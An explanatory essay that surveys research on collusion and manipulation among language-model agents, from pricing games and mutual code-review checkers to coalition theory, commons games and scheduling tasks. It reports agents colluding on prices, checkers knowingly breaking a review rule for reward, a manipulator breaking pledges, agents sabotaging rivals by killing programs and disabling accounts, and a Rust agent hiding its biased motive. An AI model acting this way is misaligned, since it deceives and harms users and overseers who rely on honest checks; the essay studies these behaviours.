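In a market, an alliance between sellers is more clearly harmful because buyers pay higher prices. Economists often study such alliances with a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers choose the cheapest. Suppose three sellers pay 10 per unit, charge 15 and share sales of 30 units equally. Each earns 50 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 sells all 30 units and earns 120, so the sellers are tempted to keep undercutting one another until the price approaches 10.

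Sellers that expect to meet again have a reason to keep prices high, even if nobody proposes it. A seller that keeps charging 15 earns 150 over three rounds, but it earns only 120 if it cuts its price and starts a price war that wipes out all later profit.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes this game with three to eight agents. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

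Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed every price. Anthropic calls this collusion as well, but the evidence is less clear. Identical models with the same costs, instructions and listings will often calculate the same price without agreeing to, or even considering an agreement. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named a code branch "mvp-game-loop".

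Competition also pushes sellers towards a single price, so matching prices are a sign of collusion only if they stay well above cost. Anthropic's account of the game doesn't include price levels or the number of runs. Evidence that sellers punish a rival for cutting its price, or that prices rise together again after a cut, would be more convincing. Buyers lose equally from a high price whether or not the sellers agreed on it, but closing a private channel can help only if the sellers needed that channel to keep prices high.

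Similar behavior appears in double auctions, where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, the model o3 read the logs of games among models from 2025 and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal anti-competitive conduct. It gave 7 or more to 75% of games with Grok 4, 51% with o3 itself, 36% with Claude Opus 4 and 19% with Grok 3 Beta. In one game, Grok 4 set up a rotation, directed the other sellers' asking prices and told one of them to sit out when it couldn't make a profit.

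That is much more than copying a price from a board. But a judge that reads logs scores what sellers say, not how much extra buyers paid, and colluders in Colosseum sometimes made plans that gained them little. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* varies whether agents can communicate, which model they use and how much pressure they face.

### Checkers that stop checking

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested pairs of agents over ten rounds. In each round, each agent completed a task, such as finding a bug in some code, and then accepted or rejected its partner's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the complete log of what its partner did. But the agents could exchange only about 1,000 characters per round, and a typical log had 3,000 to 17,000, so the rules required them to reject.

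The reward instead favored accepting a partner's work, because the pair earned 10 points for every verdict that matched the work's true quality, and the work was usually correct. If a partner is right 87% of the time, accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

*Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, reported that collusion appeared in 94% of sequences and 66% of rounds. The first figure is right. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which rescored the published transcripts and reproduced the original results, gives 93.6% across ten models, or 468 of 500 sequences. The second figure is also plausible, because the model rates that *PROVE* lists for ten of the 50 sequences per model average 63%. These rates range from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

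The 66% is a better measure of how common the behavior was, because a sequence counts towards the 94% if both agents accept in just one of its ten rounds.

According to Luo and colleagues, collusion never appeared in the first round. An agent that followed the rule against accepting work without the log then usually learned that its verdict had been wrong, and it wrote a private note about this for later rounds. Among 100 agents running Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted work without the log. After such a note, an agent that had been rejecting work accepted it the next time in 64% of cases, compared with 11% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%.

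Rzeczpospolita describes three routes to collusion. In open negotiation, the agents discuss the fact that the log won't fit and agree to accept each other's work. This happened in 90% of trials with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In reactive yielding, one agent accepts first and earns the reward, and the other then lowers its standards too. GPT-5.6 Luna took this route in 62.5% of cases. In silent convergence, each agent decides separately that it can ignore the rule. This happened in 68% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6.

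Only open negotiation clearly counts as an agreement. In this game, an agent does better by accepting than by rejecting, whatever its partner does, so two agents can learn the same shortcut without coordinating. The game also has no third agent to exploit, so the outsider is whoever relies on the two agents to check each other's work.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether the partners depended on each other. For each of three models, Cahyono took 15 saved histories of collusion, stopped the reward and replaced one of the two partners with a fresh agent. The newcomers never accepted work without the log. The remaining partners still accepted it in 73% of their verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The collusion looks more like a habit that each agent had acquired than a deal between them, since agents who were only keeping their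 side of a deal should have stopped when the new partner gave them nothing in return.

If yielding is reactive, a newcomer should give in more readily beside an agent that already accepts. Cahyono also replaced partners while the reward continued, and found a clear effect in only one of the three models. Newcomers running Gemini accepted 49% of the time beside an agent that had already colluded, compared with 22% when both agents were new. The difference was small and unreliable for GPT-6-Luna, and there was none for DeepSeek.

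### What might explain it?

The best-supported explanation is that collusion among the checkers starts when they are rewarded for breaking the rule. Cahyono ran 45 pairs for ten rounds without any reward, and none colluded. Zeng and Rudzicz found that removing the instruction to maximize survival and points had a weaker effect. GPT-4.1 then accepted the "unfair" hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, but it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1 also accepted less often, while the other models barely changed.

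Reward doesn't explain why collusion continues, though. After pairs began to collude, Cahyono told them they would receive no more rewards. They still accepted each other's work without the log in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model. An unexplained penalty of 10 points for each such acceptance had no reliable effect either. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case.

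Rzeczpospolita reports another result that is hard to explain if the agents were only seeking points. When Shi, Zhang and Yang rewarded agents just for accepting, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. An agent seeking only points should have accepted more often. Perhaps these agents break a rule more readily when they can justify it as making their verdicts more accurate.

In the standard game, each agent receives its points along with a review showing whether its verdict was right, so it may be trying to earn points or to be correct. Researchers could separate these two goals by giving some pairs only the review and others only the points.

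Similarity between agents explains matching prices better than it explains the checkers' behavior. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a fresh agent of a different model while the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, so the agents didn't have to be copies of each other. Cahyono also cites pricing experiments in which language models of different sizes still colluded with each other, but not with a simpler kind of learning program.

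Models from different developers may also identify the same profitable choices but cooperate to different degrees. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models and finds similar strategic skill but a 48-fold spread in cooperation. A model's developer explains more of the differences in cooperation and trust than its size or generation does.

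Similarity can even break up a coalition. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Researchers could test how much similarity matters in the pricing game by replacing the sellers one at a time with models from other developers, leaving only the public board, and seeing whether prices fall.

Agents may also be imitating people. Language models learn from text full of cartels, conspiracies and betrayals, and a secret channel or a price war may prompt them to copy what they have read. This could explain the strong effects of wording, but so could safety training that teaches a model to react to words such as "unfair". None of these experiments separates the two explanations. An experiment could test for imitation by presenting the pricing game as a market to some agents and showing others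 the same payoffs as unlabelled numbers. Imitation would be a likely cause if collusion disappeared without the market story, but the payoffs would matter more if it persisted.

Misread instructions could explain part of the tool results, because a player offered a tool by the game's designer may reasonably conclude that it is part of the game. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this by changing the offer so that it no longer came from the designer. Most models accepted as often as before, but GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B stopped accepting it.

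The checkers are harder to excuse in this way. Their instructions asked them to maximize their reward while complying with the rule, and they followed the rule in the first round. One agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, later broke it knowingly. In the reasoning that Rzeczpospolita quotes, the agent noted that its instructions required it to reject, called them only a guideline, and accepted in order to maximize its gain.

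The rule was still odd, because it made approval impossible even for good work. To test whether this caused the collusion, Cahyono let former colluders send complete logs and gave one agent in each pair faulty work. Their partners accepted only 2 of the 135 faulty pieces, so the colluders could still check work properly when the rule allowed good work to pass.

Luo and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B in a version where agents could send complete logs from the start. In 47.5% of their verdicts, the agents still accepted work without a verbatim copy of the log. Some had received a nearly complete or reformatted copy, but even under a more lenient check, agents accepted work without the full log in 35% of verdicts. An impossible rule makes this kind of collusion much more likely, but agents also skip checks they could have made.

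## Why would a coalition turn on the agents that cooperate?

Two agents that want to exploit a third must choose whom to leave out. Suppose agents A, B and C divide 12 points by majority vote. An equal split gives each of them 4, but any two can outvote the third and take 6 each. C keeps its agreements with probability 0.9 and never retaliates. B keeps its agreements with probability 0.8, and if A excludes it, B retaliates and A loses r points. If A's partner breaks their agreement, A gets nothing from the vote.

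A expects 0.9 × 6 − r = 5.4 − r points from joining C against B, and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points from joining B against C. So A turns on C only when r is above 0.6, and prefers C as its partner when r is lower.

Cooperative agents are therefore both the best partners and the safest to turn on. C's honesty always counts in its favor here, but C is at risk because A loses nothing by excluding it and might lose a lot by excluding B. If C kept every agreement, B would have to inflict more than 1.2 points of damage before A turned on C. If B and C were equally reliable, any damage at all would be enough.

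C can protect itself without being as vengeful as B. Suppose A loses s points if it excludes C. Joining B is then worth 4.8 − s to A, and A prefers C as long as s is greater than r − 0.6. If B can do 1 point of damage (r = 1), C needs to be able to do only a little over 0.4.

Whether an agent is tempted to exclude another also depends on how far it can trust its partner. An equal split gives A 4 points for certain, so if nobody retaliates, A gains by ganging up only if its partner keeps its word more than two-thirds of the time. In Cooperate to Compete, agents kept 70% of their agreements and people kept 65%. At those rates, ganging up would be worth an average of 4.2 points with an agent and 3.9 with a person, which is slightly more than an equal split in the first case and slightly less in the second.

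### Hedonic games and stable groups

Game theorists study choices like A's with hedonic games, in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to and cares only about who else is in its own group. A partition puts every agent in exactly one group, and an agent can also be in a group by itself. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, apply this idea to language models and use three standard tests of whether a partition will last:

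- A partition is Nash-stable if no agent, acting alone, would rather move to another group or be by itself. The test doesn't ask whether the other group wants the newcomer.
- It is individually stable if no agent can gain by moving without making someone in the receiving group worse off.
- It is core-stable if no set of agents could leave together and all be better off.

These tests give opposite results for A, B and C. Suppose that everyone keeps their promises, nobody retaliates, and each group splits its points equally. If all three stay together, each gets 4. An agent that left alone would get nothing, because it couldn't win a vote, so the partition is Nash-stable. But A and B could leave together and get 6 each, so it isn't core-stable.

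Now suppose A and B have left. C gets nothing and would like to join them for a share of 4, so the new partition isn't Nash-stable. But C's arrival would cut A's and B's shares from 6 to 4, and they would object, so the partition is individually stable. It is also core-stable, because neither A nor B can do better than 6.

Nash stability therefore does not protect an agent from being excluded by the others. The equal split is Nash-stable even though two agents would gain by abandoning the third together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes more generally that a Nash-stable partition may still allow several agents to gain by deviating together.

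If the agents can also bargain over shares, no division is secure. C could offer A 7 points, more than the 6 that A gets from B, and keep 5. B could then make C a better offer, and so on. A secure division would have to give every pair at least 12 points, because any pair can take all 12. The three pairs would then add up to at least 36 points. That sum counts each agent twice, so the agents would need at least 18 points in total, and there are only 12 to share. The agent left out of the coalition can always offer enough to get back in, if another agent believes its offer. A reputation for keeping promises helps most here, because A should value an offer of 7 points from C at 6.3, and the same offer from B at only 5.6.

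### What the stability guarantees assume

Real agents also make mistakes when they compare groups. Guo and colleagues call an agent's preferences ε-rational if it reliably picks the better group when the difference in value is greater than ε. For smaller differences, it may pick either. In the three-agent example, if A has an ε of 0.5, it will reliably join C when r is below 0.1 and reliably turn on C when r is above 1.1. Between those values, A may either join C or turn on it.

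Guo and colleagues prove that a Nash-stable partition exists, and that agents can find it quickly, if several conditions hold. Replacing a member with a more capable one must never make a group less valuable. Whenever an agent moves to improve its own position, the total value of all the groups must also rise. Any two possible groups must either be worth the same to an agent or differ in value by at least some amount δ, and ε must be less than half of δ.

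The models Guo and colleagues tested don't meet the last condition. In their experiment δ is about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04. They estimate ε at 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3 70B. They acknowledge this and offer a second, weaker guarantee, a minimum probability that the agents reach a stable partition. It depends mainly on consistency, which is the chance that an agent gives the same answer when it compares the same two groups again.

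For six agents with a consistency of 0.86, the formula multiplies three factors:

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

The first factor covers about five close decisions and the second about ten easy ones. The third is the chance that agents who answer consistently end up in a stable partition. Guo and colleagues took its value, 0.90, from their own experiments. With the theoretical minimum of 0.38 instead, the guarantee would have dropped to about 0.15.

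The experiment covered 2,400 attempts to form groups, most of them with two agents from each of the three models. The agents had to answer questions that called for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. When the researchers only asked each agent which group it preferred, 41.8% of attempts ended in a Nash-stable partition. Asking agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and also telling them to compare the members' skills, the costs of coordination and their own expected share raised it to 73.2%.

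These percentages describe what the agents said they wanted, which isn't the same as what was good for them. In the researchers' formula, a group's value is the average of its best score in each skill, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a group of k agents, and the members share that value equally. An agent working alone would get between 0.51 and 0.57, depending on its skills, while each member of the best pair would get only about 0.19. The only Nash-stable partition has all six agents working alone, yet the groups had 2.1 members on average.

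In one published example, a GPT-4 agent joined two others because their knowledge complemented its skill in mathematics, and the attempt ended in a partition that counts as stable. Joining cut the agent's share from 0.57 to 0.04, according to the formula. That loss is much larger than any of the estimated values of ε, so an ε-rational agent should not have joined. The agents seem to have given teamwork more weight than it has in the formula, or misjudged what they would lose by it.

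The model also leaves out most of what matters to C. Agents differ in skill, but their profiles don't record whether they keep promises, so no agent can choose or reject a partner for being cooperative. A group's value depends only on its own members, so a coalition can't take anything from an outsider. With only three agents, A could include B's retaliation in the value of joining C, since B is always the one left out. In a larger system, the damage from retaliation would depend on how the outsiders organize themselves, which hedonic games exclude by definition.

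Both guarantees also assume that agents report their preferences truthfully. Guo and colleagues expect that lying would usually hurt the liar, but they concede that a strategic agent might manipulate where others end up, as two agents that wanted to shut out a third would. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent, but that wouldn't make a coalition treat others any better, because an agent A that always joins B against C is already perfectly consistent.

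### One defector among cooperators

In theory, then, cooperative agents aren't always the natural victims. To study whether they are easier to exploit in practice, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, placed one uncooperative agent in a group of four that draws on a shared resource, such as a stock of fish. In each of up to twelve rounds, the agents talk and then decide how much to take. The group fails if the resource runs out.

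Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for the uncooperative agent before the game, rejected any that broke the rules, chose the best of the rest, and revised it after every round. The plans covered six kinds of behavior: open greed, false promises, threats, punishment, grabbing resources early, and panic buying.

The researchers summarize the contrast starkly. Cooperative agents survived all twelve rounds without overusing the resource, while an uncooperative agent could cause a collapse within one to seven rounds. But full survival among cooperators applies to only two of the six models they tested:

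| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Rounds survived, one defector | Runs that lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 100% | 6.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 100% | 5.2 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 80% | 3.5 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 20% | 2.0 | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 33% | 4.6 | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |

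Groups of Mistral 7B agents collapsed in the first round with or without a defector. They were bad at managing the resource, so their failure isn't evidence of exploitation. The two GPT models provide the clearest evidence of exploitation because their cooperative groups had no other problems.

A defector harms the group but may not do well itself. In the GPT-5-mini groups, the average catch per agent fell from 120 to 55 units, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents catch the same amount, rose from 0 to 0.2. If the three cooperative agents caught equal amounts, these averages imply that the defector took about 45% of the total, or roughly 99 units, compared with 40 for each cooperator. The same calculation for GPT-4.1-mini gives about 105 and 29.

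This estimate is rough because the averages combine six kinds of behavior, but it suggests that the defectors earned much more than their victims and still less than the 120 units they would have had by cooperating. A coalition that exploits its neighbors this aggressively destroys the shared resource it depends on. To profit for long, it would have to take less or find a victim whose losses didn't shrink that resource.

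Punishment was the least destructive of the six behaviors. In one plan, the agent catches a modest amount and warns that it will take 40 units in every later round if anyone else exceeds a limit of 8. Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute the greater stability to the agent acting only after someone else breaks the limit. Like B in the three-agent example, it can deter any agent that takes its threat seriously. But once it starts taking 40 units, the cooperative agents lose their fish along with the offender.

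All the agents drew on the same stock, so they all suffered when it ran out. The experiment had no coalition, and the defector didn't pick a victim. The results show that a cooperative group can be fragile, but they can't show that any agent seeks out cooperative agents to exploit.

### Pledges that win trust

A defector can do better by persuading others to keep contributing. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested this with a game called Village Commons. In each of eight rounds, six agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8 and shares it equally. Agents can send private messages, pledge a contribution in advance, pay to inspect one another, and vote for penalties.

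At a multiplier of 1.8, each token put in the pool returns 0.3 tokens to each of the six agents, including the giver. The giver loses 0.7 tokens overall, while the other five gain 1.5 between them. The group as a whole does best when everyone contributes, but each agent does better by keeping its own tokens while the others contribute.

The researchers ran 540 games, each with one of six leading models as the possible manipulator. The other five agents were always cheaper models with neutral instructions. In one published game, the manipulator was Claude Opus 4.7, which was told to enrich itself through deception, and to build trust and then exploit it. In the first round, it wrote to all five others, proposing that everyone contribute at least 15 tokens and pledging 15 itself, but it gave 10.

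Four of the others gave 15 tokens each. The sixth agent announced that it would be cautious and contribute only 12, and it did. The pool came to 82 tokens and paid each agent 24.6. Before the cost of inspections, the manipulator ended the round with 34.6 tokens, the cautious agent with 32.6, and the four that gave 15 with 29.6 each. By giving 5 tokens less than it had pledged, the manipulator gained 3.5 and cost each of the others 1.5.

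The agents also misdirected two of the three inspections in that round, targeting the cautious agent, which was honest about giving less. Only the cautious agent inspected the manipulator. Nobody had evidence of a broken pledge when the round began, so a modest promise may have looked more suspicious than a generous one. Over the eight rounds, the manipulator fell short of its pledges by an average of 7.5 tokens a round, and nobody publicly accused it of free-riding.

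This is a single game, and the manipulator was following instructions. Across all the games, an agent's instructions affected its contributions about three times as much as the next most important factor. Grok 4 contributed everything when its instructions forbade manipulation and kept 96% of its tokens when they encouraged it. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost all of its tokens when it was allowed to deceive. The main measure also counts every token an agent keeps as exploitation, so an openly selfish agent that promises nothing gets the worst possible score without manipulating anyone. A gap between what an agent pledges and what it contributes is better evidence that it exploited trust.

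In the published round, the most generous agents earned less than the cautious one, even though the cautious one deceived nobody. This follows from the rules of the game, under which cooperative agents lose more even if nobody singles them out. The manipulator sent its proposal to all five agents and could not take more from one than from another, because the pool is split equally.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding also tested the six models in five other situations, including bargaining, sales and a hiring-style committee, for a total of 13,590 scenarios. A model's tendency to manipulate in one situation barely predicted its tendency in another. Across the first five situations, the average rank correlation between model rankings was 0.055. The correlation between Village Commons and a debate task was −0.60, so the models that exploited the village most tended to be among the less manipulative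 debaters.

That makes it harder for an agent like A to choose sensibly. It needs good estimates of how reliable B and C are, and their behavior in other tasks may be a poor guide. An agent that has watched C keep its promises in a software project has learned little about what C will do in a negotiation. A coalition that picks its members or its victims by reputation may often choose wrongly.

### Are cooperative agents easy to sway?

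One finding appears to point the other way. *Beyond Vibe Decision Theory*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, examines models in strategic games where explicit advice conflicts with the description of the situation. Cooperative advice shifted the models towards cooperation by up to 34% in competitive situations, while advice to compete had an effect of at most 2% in cooperative ones.

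If that holds more widely, a coalition would struggle to turn cooperative agents against each other. An outsider that refuses to betray its partners is a poor recruit, which gives the whole group some protection. It would also mean models in a cooperative setting are less suggestible than one might fear.

But an agent that is hard to corrupt may still be easy to exploit. C, in the three-agent example, never retaliates. If an agent keeps cooperating when somebody advises it to compete, it may also keep cooperating when it ought to defend itself. The other half of the result is more worrying because, if friendly advice can make an agent cooperate in a competitive game, a rival can give that advice, wait for the agent to cooperate, and then defect. The paper measures changes in the agents' choices, but to find out which agents are easier to exploit, researchers would also have to measure how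 much the agents lose by those choices.

A very small signal can change an agent's choice. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites an experiment with a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation has a high payoff only if the others cooperate too. Without communication, nobody cooperated. When each agent could broadcast a single word beforehand, cooperation rose to 96.7%. This helps when the agents are honest, but a liar can exploit it, because the agents act on a word that anyone can send without penalty and that they can't check. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* therefore studies agents that signal cooperation and then defect.

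The two results suggest that readiness to cooperate depends at least as much on the situation as on the agent. A coalition could make an ordinary agent more trusting by describing a contest as a joint project, so it might not need to find an unusually trusting victim.

### Losing without a coalition

An agent that refuses to fight can lose even if no coalition forms against it. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible jobs. Each had to rewrite the same program, on the same machine, in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

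Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and the agents began to sabotage one another. They shut down rival programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own code as somebody else's. Anthropic distinguishes four ways in which a conflict could end:

- by force, when an agent locked the others out of the machine
- by passivity, when all the agents but one refused to take part any longer
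- by truce, when all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down
- not at all, when the fight continued until time ran out

Newer models were much better at reaching a truce. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents recognized that they had conflicting instructions, apologized for the sabotage, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

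Passivity is the ending that matters most for cooperative agents. Two agents decide not to escalate, and the third gets what it wants. The two lose because their rival can stop them without consequences, which is also what makes C a safe victim. They outnumber the winner, so this can't be a majority exploiting a minority. Their restraint may still be right, since a longer fight could damage the system for everyone, but their users don't get the work they asked for.

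A truce can also favor one side. Mythos-class models often locked out the other agents before making peace, and an agent that has won a fight can negotiate from a stronger position. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust, and reminded itself not to let that motive show. The other two accepted the result and gave up their own tasks.

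The two losing agents cooperated with a procedure that a competitor had quietly biased in its own favor. It was reasonable to accept a contest, because Rust may have been the best choice on speed, but they trusted an interested party to propose the test. This is closer to exploiting cooperative agents than the lockouts are, and it left all three agents on good terms.

None of these endings involved a two-against-one alliance, but that is weak evidence about whether agents would form them elsewhere. A program can be rewritten in Go or in Rust, but two agents can't divide it between them as A and B divide their points. If the Go and Rust agents removed the third, they would still be in conflict with each other. Anthropic could give two of the agents a lasting reason to ally by letting them accept a common language that the third can't accept.

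All three agents in each run were also copies of one model, so when one gave up and another didn't, the difference came from what had happened to them during the run, not from one being more cooperative by character. A better test of whether cooperative models lose would put a Mythos 5 agent on the same machine as two Opus 4.6 agents and count how often each got its way.

### Were the victims chosen?

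There is good evidence that cooperative agents lose more when others don't cooperate, but almost no evidence that other agents target them for cooperating. In the fishing and village games, the damage spreads across the whole group. In the Colosseum experiments, the researchers chose the coalition's members at random, so the coalition didn't choose its victims.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines more directly how agents choose a victim. Twelve agents vote on whom to remove, aiming to reduce the group to three or fewer. Each agent is labeled with a model family, and the label may be false. One GPT model that believed it was a Gemma calculated that a removal would need at least eight votes, and it proposed starting with agent 2 because agent 2 was on the GPT side. Another message proposed the same target and mentioned its family.

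Neither message mentions anything agent 2 had done. Its label was enough to make it a target, and the first agent was unknowingly campaigning against its own family. The transcripts show that a coalition can pick its victim without considering cooperation, though a couple of examples can't show how common this is. In the first round of a game, agents have no record of each other's behavior, so a label may be one of the few differences they can see.

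*Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins* reports that models in simulated workplaces formed coalitions, took credit for work and issued ultimatums without being instructed to coerce anyone. Taking credit hurts whoever did the work, so its victims are contributors whether or not the coalition prefers a generous colleague to a difficult one. Testing for that preference would require giving the models a choice between at least two contributors, one of whom was more likely to object.

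Agents also show small signs of valuing cooperative partners. When GPT-4.1 accepted secret hints in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, it nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to share them with, the model that refused such offers as unfair. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the most reliable and the most successful model in Cooperate to Compete, but it also deceived others more often than the average agent, so its success may be due as much to deception as to reliability.

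A fairly small experiment based on the three-agent example could settle the question. Researchers would give A written records of how B and C had behaved in earlier games and let it choose which of them to exclude. B and C would be copies of the same model with the same skills and neutral labels. The records would vary in how reliable each agent had been and whether it had retaliated. If the records made no difference, A would exclude C about half the time, usually in 40 to 60 of 100 trials.

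If A thinks as the example assumes, it will exclude C when B is known to retaliate heavily, and choose C as its partner when B is harmless. That would mean agents target those that don't retaliate, and a cooperative agent could protect itself by becoming slightly more willing to retaliate. If A excluded the more reliable agent even when neither ever retaliated, A would be excluding it for cooperating.

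## How does a coalition work on the agents outside it?

A coalition can profit from outsiders in several ways. Its members can take supplies that outsiders need, or give them advice that mainly benefits the coalition. Several members can repeat the same false claim so that it sounds like independent testimony. They can also offer to help an outsider on the condition that it does something it shouldn't.

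Researchers have tested all four methods, mostly by instructing some agents to use them. The outsiders had ordinary instructions, so they weren't told how to react.

### Taking what others need

The hospital task that Nakamura and colleagues built for Colosseum has two kinds of agent. Department agents run services such as triage, radiology and surgery, and schedule patients who need several treatments in a fixed order. A single agent, the provisioner, holds a stockpile of supplies, such as anesthetics, and can move them to and from the hospitals.

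The scoring rules make the provisioner powerful. The team earns 1,000 points for each patient who completes every treatment, minus the hours it took. It loses 500 points for each treatment an unfinished patient is missing, and 300 for each treatment that goes ahead without its supplies. Hospitals lose 10 points for every unit left over at the end, but the provisioner can keep any amount of stock without penalty.

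Suppose a surgery department has no anesthetic and two operations to schedule, each of which needs one unit. If the provisioner sends two units, the department loses nothing. If it keeps them, the rules count the shortage against the department, which loses 600 points while the provisioner loses none. Cancelling the operations would lose the department even more points, so it has no better choice and its regret doesn't rise.

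The researchers tried coalitions that included the provisioner and coalitions made up only of departments from one hospital. They gave each coalition one of three goals. A covert coalition had to benefit itself while leaving the team's total unchanged, and a self-promoting one had to benefit itself with no such limit. A self-sacrificing coalition had to damage the team even at its own expense. The table gives the whole team's regret, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result:

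| Coalition's goal | Team regret, with the provisioner | Team regret, departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Covert gain | 0.04–0.09 | close to normal |
| Self-promotion | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Self-sacrificing sabotage | 0.16–0.30 | 0.07–0.20 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that coalitions achieve their goals much more reliably when they include the provisioner. Those seeking their own gain kept their members' regret between 0.02 and 0.08 and usually did better than the outsiders. Covert coalitions of departments had regrets of 0.20 to 0.32.

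Part of that gap may come from how the task is scored. The published rules list no points that the provisioner can win or lose by moving supplies, so its own regret is probably close to zero whatever it does. Adding it to a coalition would then automatically lower the coalition's average. In a coalition of two, a department's regret of 0.20 to 0.32 would become an average of 0.10 to 0.16. That is still well above 0.08, so the provisioner probably does help its partners, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

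The sabotage results don't have this problem, because they measure damage to the whole team. Coalitions with the provisioner generally did more damage than coalitions of departments, though the ranges overlap. Among the coalitions of departments, those running GPT models raised team regret to between 0.13 and 0.20, while those running Kimi-K2-Instruct raised it to 0.07. All these figures come from five random seeds.

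Departments can do less damage because they control less. Nakamura and colleagues prove that a coalition can never lower the team's score by more than the difference between the best and worst possible scores, and that it can lower the score by that much if it controls everything that affects it. A surgery department, for example, can schedule its own operations badly but can't leave radiology without supplies.

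When a coalition that included the provisioner pursued its own gain, the team's total was normal, even if the coalition's instructions set no limit on the damage, so a manager who watched only that total would have had no reason to suspect anything. In the fishing games of the previous section, a greedy agent could be detected because it emptied the lake, but an agent that decides who gets supplies first can favor its coalition partners without lowering the total.

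### Advice that sounds helpful

A coalition without control over supplies has to rely on persuasion. Nakamura and colleagues tested three tactics in the Jira task, where a critical ticket counts four times as much towards the priority bonus as a low-priority one:

- In helpful misdirection, a colluder presents a poor choice as being in the outsider's own interest.
- In an authority nudge, it claims a role such as organizer, so that its advice takes priority.
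- In a reciprocity trade, it presents something as a favor and then asks for a favor in return.

Colluders planned these moves in private. In one run with the authority tactic, the agent Afton proposed to its partner Sheri that they keep each other informed about the tickets they wanted. Afton would take a higher-priority ticket while suggesting low-priority ones to the other agents.

The researchers compared coalitions using each tactic with a coalition that had the same model and network of contacts but no persuasion tactic. At least one tactic lowered the coalition's regret in every combination of model and network except GPT-4o-mini in a network where every agent could talk to every other. Helpful misdirection worked most consistently. The other two tactics sometimes backfired badly. The authority nudge raised the coalition's regret by up to 2.65 times, and the reciprocity trade raised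 it by up to 2.77 times.

Bold claims backfired because the colluders got in each other's way. Such claims may persuade outsiders to leave the best ticket alone, but if two colluders then claim it, both incur the penalty for duplicates. The coalition still has to decide which member takes that ticket and which takes the second-best. Colluders using helpful misdirection were more cautious and preferred small nudges, so they collided less often.

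The multiples are worst cases, and the coalitions they are measured against may have had little regret to begin with. They are better evidence that pressure can fail than of how much regret it usually adds.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that persuasion succeeds when it uses false claims that are hard to check. In the Jira task, these are probably claims about the speaker's own costs, since each agent knows only its own. An outsider can easily test advice that a certain ticket would suit it, but it can't test a colluder's statement that the urgent ticket suits the colluder far better. Such a lie is easy for the coalition to tell and hard to guard against, because an honest colleague would often say the same thing, and an outsider that distrusted every such statement would lose the benefit of honest advice.

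### One claim from several agents

Several agents repeating a lie can make it more convincing than one agent could. Suppose an agent is scheduling a meeting and thinks a colleague is equally likely to be available or away. Three other agents, each right three times out of four, tell it that the colleague is away. How much it should believe them depends on where they got the information, which it can't tell from the messages. If they found out separately, the first message raises the probability that the colleague is away to 75%, the second to 90% and the third to about 96%. If all three copied the same source, the probability should stay at 75% after the first message. If a coalition invented the story, the messages are no evidence, and the probability should stay at 50%.

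Nakamura and colleagues tested this in a meeting-scheduling task with agents running GPT-4.1-mini. Several adversaries repeatedly broadcast the same false claim about one victim, for example that it would be away all week on a trip. The researchers varied the number of adversaries and which agents could talk to each other. The network was either fully connected, a line, a star around one central agent, or random.

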